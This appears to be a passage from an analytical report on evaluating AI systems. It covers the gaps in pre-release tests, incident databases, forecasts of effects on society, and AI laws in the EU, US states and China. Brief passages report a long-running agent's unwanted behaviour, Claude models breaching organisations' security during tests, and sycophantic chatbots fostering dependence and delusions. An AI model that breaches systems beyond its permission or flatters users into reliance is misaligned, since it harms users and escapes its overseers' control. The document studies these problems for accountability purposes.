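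OpenAI had a similar experience with an AI agent designed to work alone for very long periods. Its release tests missed unwanted behaviour that staff noticed during supervised use by a limited group inside the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had observed, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

Model tests alone also can't show where the pass mark should be, because that takes evidence about what level of flattery, for example, is harmful. Bengio and colleagues also report that models are getting better at recognising tests. This affects the sceptic's plan more than it affects monitoring.

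### The advantage of hindsight

It is easy to design a test for a failure that has already happened. Before April 2025, OpenAI would have had to pick sycophancy from a long list of things that could go wrong with an update. A fairer exercise would be to give evaluators an unreleased model and a fixed budget, record what they find, and compare it with the incidents of the following year.

The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o show why this matters. In hindsight, "slightly off" may sound like a clearer warning than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not said how often testers had similar doubts about the ones that caused no trouble. If they worried about every update, their doubts would have done little to help identify a harmful one.

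### Incident databases

Incident databases seem the obvious place to find a larger and less selective sample than five famous cases, but nobody appears to have published a study that matches their entries with the evaluations that could have caught the incidents. Rauh and colleagues counted the evaluations for each kind of risk, but not how many real incidents those evaluations would have detected.

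The incident databases are not designed for tracing incidents back to tests. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, consists of an AI-written summary and a reason for classifying the event as an incident. It attributes the breach to badly configured test environments. That is useful, but to apply the five questions, a researcher would also need to know which tests the developer had run, what they showed and who saw the results. Very few developers have published this information, though OpenAI did in its account of the GPT-4o update.

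Incidents are difficult to count because databases group them differently. The OECD entry covers break-ins at three organisations, while the AI Incident Database's *Claude* page lists the compromise of one real company during a test of Claude Opus 4.7 as a separate incident. A study based on one database could therefore count one incident where a study based on the other counted several, which would change each layer's share of the total.

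Both databases also depend heavily on news reports, and journalists prefer cases with a named victim and a striking quotation, so the number of articles about an incident measures public interest better than harm. Lawsuits have similar limits. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI in early 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Some of that growth may reflect more harm, but families also hear about earlier suits and lawyers look for clients.

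Some incidents would never have reached a journalist if the developer had kept quiet. These include the false police tip, which the police had not noticed, and the break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found three of the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered a fourth break-in only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No outsider could have run these searches, and a developer that searched less carefully would have fewer incidents on its public record.

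### Harms that leave no incident

Many of the effects in the experiments and surveys would not appear in any incident database, however good its sources. Nobody would report the slight drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured to a newspaper, and most people affected would not notice it. If hundreds of millions of people became slightly lonelier or began to write alike, there would still be no specific victim or date to record. Analyzing incidents will therefore always make the outer layers look less necessary than they are.

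Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which use looked worrying but no harm followed. The borderline cases would provide part of the comparison missing from Adler's analysis, because researchers could see which warning signs also appear when nothing goes wrong. These cases would not reveal effects too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation.

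## Estimating effects on society before release

Some effects are too small and too widespread to produce an incident to investigate, so a developer that wants to know about them before a release has to estimate them. Weidinger and colleagues list three groups of methods for the systemic layer: staged release and pilot studies, impact assessments, and forecasts and simulations. The groups differ mainly in how many people must already be using a system before there is anything to measure.

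### Staged release and pilot studies

The best-known example of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between the stages, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

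The ratings were useful because they showed that the last and largest increase in size made the model's text only slightly more credible. The lack of observed misuse is harder to interpret, because the smaller versions may not have been worth misusing, or people may have misused them without anyone noticing. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's version did little to protect the public.

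OpenAI released progressively larger models to everyone, and it could not take back a version once people had downloaded it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead admit growing groups of users and cut off access if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with its long-running agent. This limits the damage from mistakes, but a small group of users can't produce effects that require many users. Even a limited release may also harm some of its users.

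A pilot study can include a control group. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, that gave randomly selected software developers an AI assistant that suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 per cent. The companies ran the trials as part of their normal business, so the conditions were realistic. But the result describes developers at three firms, and it doesn't show what happens when every firm has the same tool and demand for new software is limited.

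### Impact assessments

An impact assessment before deployment usually consists of guiding questions about whom a system might harm and how. An assessment after deployment looks for changes in data on jobs, prices, pollution or anything else the system may have affected. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) in effect carried out a retrospective assessment of AI coding tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to help determine when each developer adopted which tool.

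They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with people who seemed not to be using AI at the time would have been less reliable, because many of those people were probably using it privately. The table shows the average output of developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

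| Stage of production | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. MIT Sloan quotes an economist at the school who hears of developers doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. Both can be true, because somebody still has to review the code and decide whether to ship it. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what comes out of the previous stage and new human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula is:

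output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose that code, human effort and output all start at 1. If effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. This example weights code and effort equally for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, more code alone can raise output only by a limited amount, whatever the weights.

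Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues reduced this concern by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. It also does not measure quality directly. Data from four app marketplaces are discouraging, because the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not.

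The study covers 2022 to 2026, so it came far too late to inform the release of the first tools, but it could improve a forecast for the next one. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. A forecaster who assumed the same ratio for later tools would have predicted that a 180 per cent rise in commits would bring a 50 per cent rise in releases. That is still too high, but much closer than assuming that releases would rise by the same percentage as commits.

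### Electricity, an effect with a measurable unit

A forecast is easiest when the total effect is the sum of many small and similar parts. The electricity needed to run a chatbot is a good example:

yearly use = average energy per request × requests per day × 365

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT request used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how the company had calculated this. A month later, OpenAI said ChatGPT received 2.5 billion requests a day. Multiplying the two figures gives 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 310 gigawatt-hours a year.

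The number of requests is the more uncertain term. In December 2024, Altman said users sent ChatGPT 1 billion messages a day. A forecaster who knew the exact energy per request but assumed constant traffic would have predicted 124 gigawatt-hours a year. By July, that forecast would have been 60 per cent too low.

The energy used per request changes over time. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. Multiplying a median by the number of requests can underestimate total energy use, because a few very long requests can push the average well above the median. What counts as a request can also change, since an AI agent may turn one instruction into hundreds of calls to the model. A developer can measure all this before release by running the finished model on a sample of realistic tasks,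 but not how many people will use the model next year, or how much more they will use it if it gets cheaper.

### Jobs and elections, where people adapt

No unit measures a model's effect on employment the way the watt-hour measures its energy use. A developer can measure how much time a model saves on a task and multiply it by the number of workers who do that task. But the effect on jobs depends on whether employers use the saved hours to produce more, shorten a waiting list or lay people off.

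Forecasters have mostly scored how exposed each job is to AI. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were. They did not predict when firms would adopt the technology or whether anyone would lose a job, so employment figures can show whether exposed jobs have fared differently from others but can't prove them wrong.

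*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to follow employment in the United States after late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent on earnings or hours.

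Both results can be right, since a fall among the youngest workers may barely change an average, and employers in the two countries hire and fire differently. Neither study covers 2026. So far, the exposure scores seem to have helped somewhat in identifying which occupations would be affected, but they did not predict the size of the effect or how it would differ between a 23-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old one. An older forecast shows how easily such scores turn into predictions of job losses. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. By 2023, the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

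Forecasts about elections were based on even less evidence. In January 2024, with dozens of countries about to vote, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and AI was a large part of the worry. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that, around major votes, AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that fact-checkers rated on its platforms.

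This is decent evidence that convincing fakes did not become widespread in 2024. It is weaker evidence about effects on votes, because nobody can rerun an election without AI, and a close result can be decided by an effect too small for any survey to detect. The warnings may also have helped to prevent the predicted harm. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the presidential vote. If a forecast leads people to take precautions that prevent the harm, it will look wrong afterwards, and the record alone doesn't distinguish it from a forecast that was wrong from the start.

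Forecasters also can't simply scale up the results of the persuasion experiments, because the participants had agreed to a conversation. A campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, while its opponents do the same with theirs. Bengio and colleagues similarly say only that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content "in experimental settings".

### The doubling of recorded software vulnerabilities

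Two effects that became obvious in 2026 make a fairer test, because people were already tracking the relevant numbers. The first concerns software flaws that attackers could exploit. An international programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many numbers the programme will issue each year. *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the February forecast, and *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports the June revision. The September projection comes from *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report about Google's vulnerability data.

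| Date in 2026 | Estimate or count for the year |
|---|---|
| February | Median forecast of 59,427, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673 |
| June | Forecast of about 66,000 |
| September | Projection of 96,000 |
| 13 November | 100,222 already recorded |

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the November count, which comes from the security company VulnCheck, and gives 48,150 as the total for 2025. The count was still within the February interval at that point, but a pace of about 11,000 a month for the rest of the year would bring it very close to the upper limit. The upper limit is also almost four times the lower one, so the interval is not much help to somebody deciding how many staff to hire.

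FIRST based its forecast on past records and publication trends, which held at first. Greig reports 5,045 disclosures in January, which would have made about 60,500 over a year, very close to FIRST's median forecast. By August there were 10,740 a month. The forecast had evidently not allowed for such a sudden change in how people find or report flaws. According to IT Pro's *CVEs are set to top 50,000 this year, marking a record high* (2026), FIRST's median forecast for 2027 was 51,018, lower than for 2026.

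People also disagreed about the cause at the time. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, checked the figures to the end of April and traced almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly scaled up. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searching. Both explanations could be right, since the cause could have changed over the year and the two organisations may have used AI.

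A capability test could have shown the direction of the effect. If a model finds real flaws in a test set, and thousands of people can use it to search the world's software, the number of known flaws will probably rise. The size of the rise depended on how many people would do this and how fast software makers would publish the results, and no test of a model measures either.

Even a perfect forecast of the number of disclosed flaws would not have shown whether the rise was good or bad. Somebody can fix a flaw once it is disclosed, but attackers exploit some of them. Cornelißen reports that the share they exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a similar share for flaws that AI discovered. If the share stays at 1.4 per cent while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited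 flaws roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Google counts far fewer, evidently by a different standard. Greig reports 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. One of these cases shows how finding flaws can help both defenders and attackers. An AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of its public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week five more. Neither count measures how quickly people install fixes or how much damage attackers do to those who don't, and whether AI has made computers less secure overall depends on both.

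### The flood of papers at arXiv

The other effect reached arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. At the earlier growth rate, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026.

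From 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, calling the rule a stopgap while it works out better practice. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Such a limit restrains only the most prolific authors, so it does not prevent an increase caused by many people each submitting one more paper than they used to.

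This flood was easier to foresee than the surge in vulnerabilities, at least in outline. The Decoder reported that arXiv had already tightened its rules for computer-science review articles and position papers in autumn 2025 because of a wave of AI-generated submissions, and had warned that other fields might follow. There was also a comparable case in book publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing a new technology with an earlier one when direct evidence is lacking, although this comparison is between two markets for the same technology.

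Part of the effect can be measured in support tickets. The September submissions produced almost 9,000 of them, or about 22 for every 100 papers. An administrator could have used a ratio like this to work out how many staff arXiv would need for 30,000, 40,000 or 60,000 submissions a month. The calculation is simple, as with electricity, but the volume is hard to predict. As in software development, checking is the bottleneck, because AI speeds up the writing while the number of people who check the result stays roughly the same.

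### Effects that belong to many models together

Nobody can say which model caused the surge in submissions to arXiv, because authors use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others, often several for one paper, and a moderator sees only the paper. A rough estimate is possible for software vulnerabilities, which are sometimes credited to their finder. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's flaws up to 9 November, about half a per cent of the total, to Anthropic's programme for finding them. Without the programme, the number of recorded flaws would still have doubled.

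To estimate what one model contributes, an evaluator would have to compare two situations:

effect of one model = outcome with all models − outcome with all the others

Suppose ten companies offer equally good writing assistants, and together they double the number of papers. If one company withdraws its assistant, its users switch to the other nine and the number of papers barely changes. By this formula, each assistant has almost no effect, and the ten effects add up to almost nothing, even though the assistants together caused all of the growth. Each of the ten developers could therefore run a careful systemic evaluation before release and honestly report an effect near zero.

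Some effects are easier to attribute to a single model or product. Electricity use can be metered for each request and assigned to a model. A model far ahead of its rivals has fewer substitutes, so it causes more of the change that follows its release. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects of coding tools over time track the dates of major model launches, which suggests that a big enough advance has a detectable effect. But even with Microsoft's records, they report their main results by type of tool, not by model. A harm may also come from one product's design, as with the images that Grok posted on X.

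Pilot studies avoid part of this difficulty because the researcher decides who gets the tool. However, a control group today would probably have access to some other AI system, so the pilot would measure the new model's advantage over existing ones. A developer choosing between two versions needs that comparison, but researchers would learn little from it about how AI as a whole is affecting an industry.

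### Shared monitoring and conditional forecasts

Defenders of systemic evaluation can reply that most people who need the results don't have to know which model was responsible. arXiv's administrators saw a problem in their own monthly counts and changed the rules without working out how much of it was due to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Within a month, they could see from the same counts that the new rule had not stopped the growth. Developers, moderators and regulators can all use a public record of this kind, and it remains useful when the models change.

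Shared monitoring still begins after the effect does, so conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first, are more useful for decisions before a release. Nobody could have known in 2024 how many researchers would write with AI by 2026, but it was possible to work out that if they doubled their output, arXiv would need twice as many moderators or a new rule. Planning for that case would have taken little work. FIRST's forecast can be used the same way. Its median was a poor guide, but FIRST also described 70,000 to 100,000 vulnerabilities as entirely possible, and a security team that had prepared for the top of that range would have been about right in mid-November.

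Bengio and colleagues used a version of this approach for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", which resembles Collingridge's dilemma but includes the risk that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Conditional forecasts are most useful for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as hiring temporary moderators or reserving capacity on a power grid. They are a much weaker basis for withholding one company's model, because their conditions usually concern what everyone else will do.

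Conditional forecasts would also be more useful if they were easier to check. FIRST published a number, an interval and a date, so anyone could see by June that the median was too low, and FIRST raised it. The job-exposure scores came with no date and no predicted change in employment. A developer could publish a forecast with its next coding model, for example that the model will raise the number of software releases by 10 per cent within a year if half of professional programmers adopt it. A year later, somebody could look up the adoption rate and the number of releases.

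## What laws and public testing programmes require

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give regulators an estimate of when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. The estimate covers what models will be able to do, and companies do not have to predict the effects on users or jobs. Several newer laws deal with chatbot users directly, but most of them require a safeguard or a disclosure and do not require anyone to measure the effect on people.

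### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. "Systemic risk" here means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of those models, not the systemic layer of evaluation. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

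The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to the experience of ordinary users, but the chapter defines it narrowly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This would include a campaign that used a chatbot to mislead voters, but probably not a chatbot that flatters a lonely person into depending on it.

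Another clause could still cover emotional reliance. It requires signatories to list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include public mental health. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could argue that emotional reliance does not meet this condition because Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, and Transluce found that older models reinforced delusions more often than newer ones. The AI Office, which oversees these duties, could answer that the chapter also treats a model's number of users as a source of risk.

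A signatory can choose how to test a model before release. The chapter's examples include question sets, red teaming and "human uplift studies", which test whether people can do more with a model than without it. It also lists surveys and interviews about effects on people, including vulnerable groups, among the ways to gather background information. Because these are only examples, a company could apparently comply without studying any users. It must also define its risk levels for the four named risks in terms of model capabilities, though it may add other measures. For manipulation, a credible test of capability may require experiments with people, because Akbulut and colleagues found that counting a model's manipulative techniques is a poor way to measure how much it influences anyone.

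Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. A trial as long as the MIT and OpenAI one would take up that whole minimum, leaving no time to recruit participants or analyse the results.

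The duties after release concern users more directly. Signatories must monitor their models, and a company that puts a model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor it there. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching public forums and analysing logs in ways that preserve privacy. The last is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic have done voluntarily. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. This access doesn't include conversation records, so an outside group could use it to repeat Transluce's tests but not the study of three million ChatGPT conversations.

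If a model's involvement leads to a death, the signatory must report it to the AI Office within 10 days of learning of that involvement. The deadline for serious harm to someone's mental health is 15 days. The signatory also sends the AI Office a full report on each model, but publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

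California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is mainly about suicide and children. The final text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish details of it. The law doesn't require anyone to test whether the protocol works. A California State Assembly analysis of the July 2025 version describes regular third-party audits with published summaries, but legislators left these out of the final law.

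From 1 July 2027, operators must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report may contain only the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and descriptions of two kinds of protocol. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the results are not included in the report. The July version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up.

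A count of referrals will be hard to interpret, partly because the report does not have to include the number of users. If two operators each report 100,000 referrals, one with a million users and the other with 50 million, their rates are 100 and 2 per thousand users. Even the rate would be ambiguous, since it rises if more users are in distress or if the detector becomes more sensitive. A product that overlooks users who need help, as ChatGPT's teen mode did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, would also report fewer referrals than one that catches them.

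New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. It does not require them to report, publish or test anything. Its definition of a companion is also narrower than California's. It covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters, and it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which more easily describes a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

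Both states require operators to remind users every three hours during continuous use that they are talking to a machine, though California requires this only for users the operator knows are minors. Nobody in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged close to three hours a day, so the reminders would reach only people who use chatbots far more than the participants did. A company could easily test whether the reminders help by varying the interval at random, but neither law requires this.

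Another New York bill, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), concerns chatbot design. It would prohibit chatbots from flattering minors, claiming a personal relationship with them, or using what they said about their health more than 12 hours earlier. The bill does not define flattery, though it defines many other terms.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

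China's rules for human-like AI services come closest to making the study of users a legal duty. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, or cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships (full Japanese translation: シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

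A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service or adds related features, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider does the assessment itself and sends the report to the provincial internet regulator. The report includes how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations, how it handles complaints, and the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service.

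A provider cannot know how long people will use a service before it opens, so this part of the assessment can only become informative later. The user thresholds help because they require a new assessment once there are usage records to examine. None of the American laws described here has a similar trigger. Still, hours of use are only a rough sign of dependence, and the assessment's list of contents does not include asking users how they are.

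Regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider on site. App stores must also verify that a service has completed its assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules don't require providers to publish the results, so outside researchers may learn little from them. Fines reach about $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health, an amount an operator in New York could owe after two days. The power to order a provider to stop the service is probably a stronger threat.

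The rules exempt customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a general chatbot that one person uses for spreadsheets and another for company. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the definitions and the use of a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They propose considering mental condition and adding a risk test in advance.

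Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China and treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages, instead of concentrating on children and suicide. The argument is good on scope but less convincing as a case for China's method. Chinese rules require providers to issue reminders to users who show signs of excessive dependence, but do not define those signs.

### Frontier laws and ordinary harm

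California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), it requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026).

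Both laws concentrate on catastrophe. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts California's threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion worth of property. Suicides after conversations with a chatbot are separate incidents, so a model could contribute to 100 of them in a year without meeting this threshold. The list of reportable incidents, which the National Law Review reproduces, includes some cases with a single victim, but only where someone has stolen or tampered with a model or its developer has lost control of it.

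Two of the cases from 2025 show how much the laws differ. If the Raine family's allegations are accurate, OpenAI would probably not have to report the same events under SB 53 today. Under SB 243, ChatGPT would need a suicide protocol if it counts as a companion chatbot. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have 10 days to report the death once it knew or reasonably suspected that its model was involved. The main duties of both California laws would not cover somebody in Allan Brooks's position, an adult with a delusion but no suicidal thoughts. In Europe his case might count as serious harm to mental health. In China the provider would have to intervene if it noticed extreme distress or signs of excessive dependence.

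The narrow focus of the frontier laws is defensible if other laws cover everyday harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most other state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. A single law covering both bioweapons and loneliness might also handle neither well. But California's SB 53 and SB 243 leave a gap, because emotional reliance and delusions in adults are too small in scale for SB 53 and mostly outside the subject of SB 243.

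### Public testing in the United States and Britain

Governments can also run or pay for evaluations. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which has three levels. In model testing, evaluators check whether an application does what its developer intended. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as ordinary users would, and evaluators study the results. Under the DeepMind scheme, model testing and most red teaming belong to the capability layer and field testing belongs to the human interaction layer, while no level covers society as a whole.

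The pilot, ARIA 0.1, used three everyday scenarios. One application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, another planned meals for people with different needs, and the third gave travel advice. The spoilers stood in for information that a system must protect, so testers could attack the application without putting anyone at risk. Putting the same application through all three levels could also show whether a good result in model testing holds up when people use the application, which it did not in the Oxford medical trial. But people are unlikely to become attached to a meal planner, so the scenarios are a poor way to study emotional reliance. Taking part is voluntary.

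The UK AI Security Institute studies people more directly. It took part in the four-week companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, and its researchers worked on the large British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In a survey published in December 2025, it found that about a third of British participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. This research measures both effects on individuals and how common a behaviour is in the population. However, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter point out that the institute has no regulation to enforce. Even if it finds that warmer chatbots produce more attachment, it cannot make a company run the same trial on its next model.

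### Duties to evaluate and duties to disclose

| Instrument | Layer reached | Who evaluates | When | Results published | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Capability; human interaction through monitoring | Developer and independent evaluators | Before and after release | Summary, where necessary | Voluntary way to meet legal duties |
| California SB 243 | Safeguards for users; no measure of outcomes required in reports | Operator | After release | Protocol details; referral counts from 2027 | In force |
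| New York companion law | Safeguards for users | No evaluation required | Not applicable | No | In force |
| China's rules | Human interaction, through records of use | Provider, with review by regulators | At launch and as use grows | No duty to publish | In force |
| California SB 53 | Mainly capability; catastrophic risk | Developer | Before and after release | Framework and release report | In force |
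| New York RAISE Act | Mainly capability; catastrophic risk | Developer | Before and after release | Risk management documents | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| NIST ARIA | Capability and human interaction | NIST, with volunteer developers | Research programme | Research reports | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | All three, depending on the study | Institute and academic partners | Mostly after release | Research papers | No power to enforce |

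Only the Chinese rules and the EU code impose something like a duty to evaluate more than the model itself. The Chinese duty is binding but relies on usage figures that the public may never see. The European duty is broader, but a company can choose methods that involve little contact with users. The two American laws in force on AI companions require protocols and notices, and the laws on frontier models require disclosures about catastrophic risk. None of these instruments requires a trial with human participants before release or an estimate of effects on employment or public trust.

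### Whether the law is ahead of the science

Critics can object that legislators are requiring measurements that nobody knows how to make. California's law does not specify which methods of measuring suicidal thoughts are evidence-based. China's rules set no threshold for excessive dependence, and researchers have not agreed on what to call it or how to measure it. A bad measure can do more damage in law than in a research paper, because companies will design their products around it. This is one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

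The usual reply is that people won't develop good measures until someone has to use them. Following this approach, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, according to the California State Assembly. The final law's main duties do not include these audits, so California will not test the approach.

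In this form, the reply is overstated. Kirk and colleagues, Transluce and the MIT and OpenAI team all developed measures of harm to users without a legal duty to do so, but such measures have not been in regular use. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI had the tools to detect flattery but did not use them as a release test. A legal duty could have closed that gap without any advance in the science.

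The objection applies much more strongly to a required score than to a required record. Banning any chatbot that makes more than 0.15 per cent of its users emotionally attached would be premature, because changing the classifier could move a product above or below that threshold. Counts of users, hours of use and referrals missed on a fixed set of test messages are far less contentious, and regulators could start collecting them now. California's legislators still have time to add the number of users and the missed referrals to SB 243 before the first reports are due in July 2027.

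## Which organisations can carry out which evaluations

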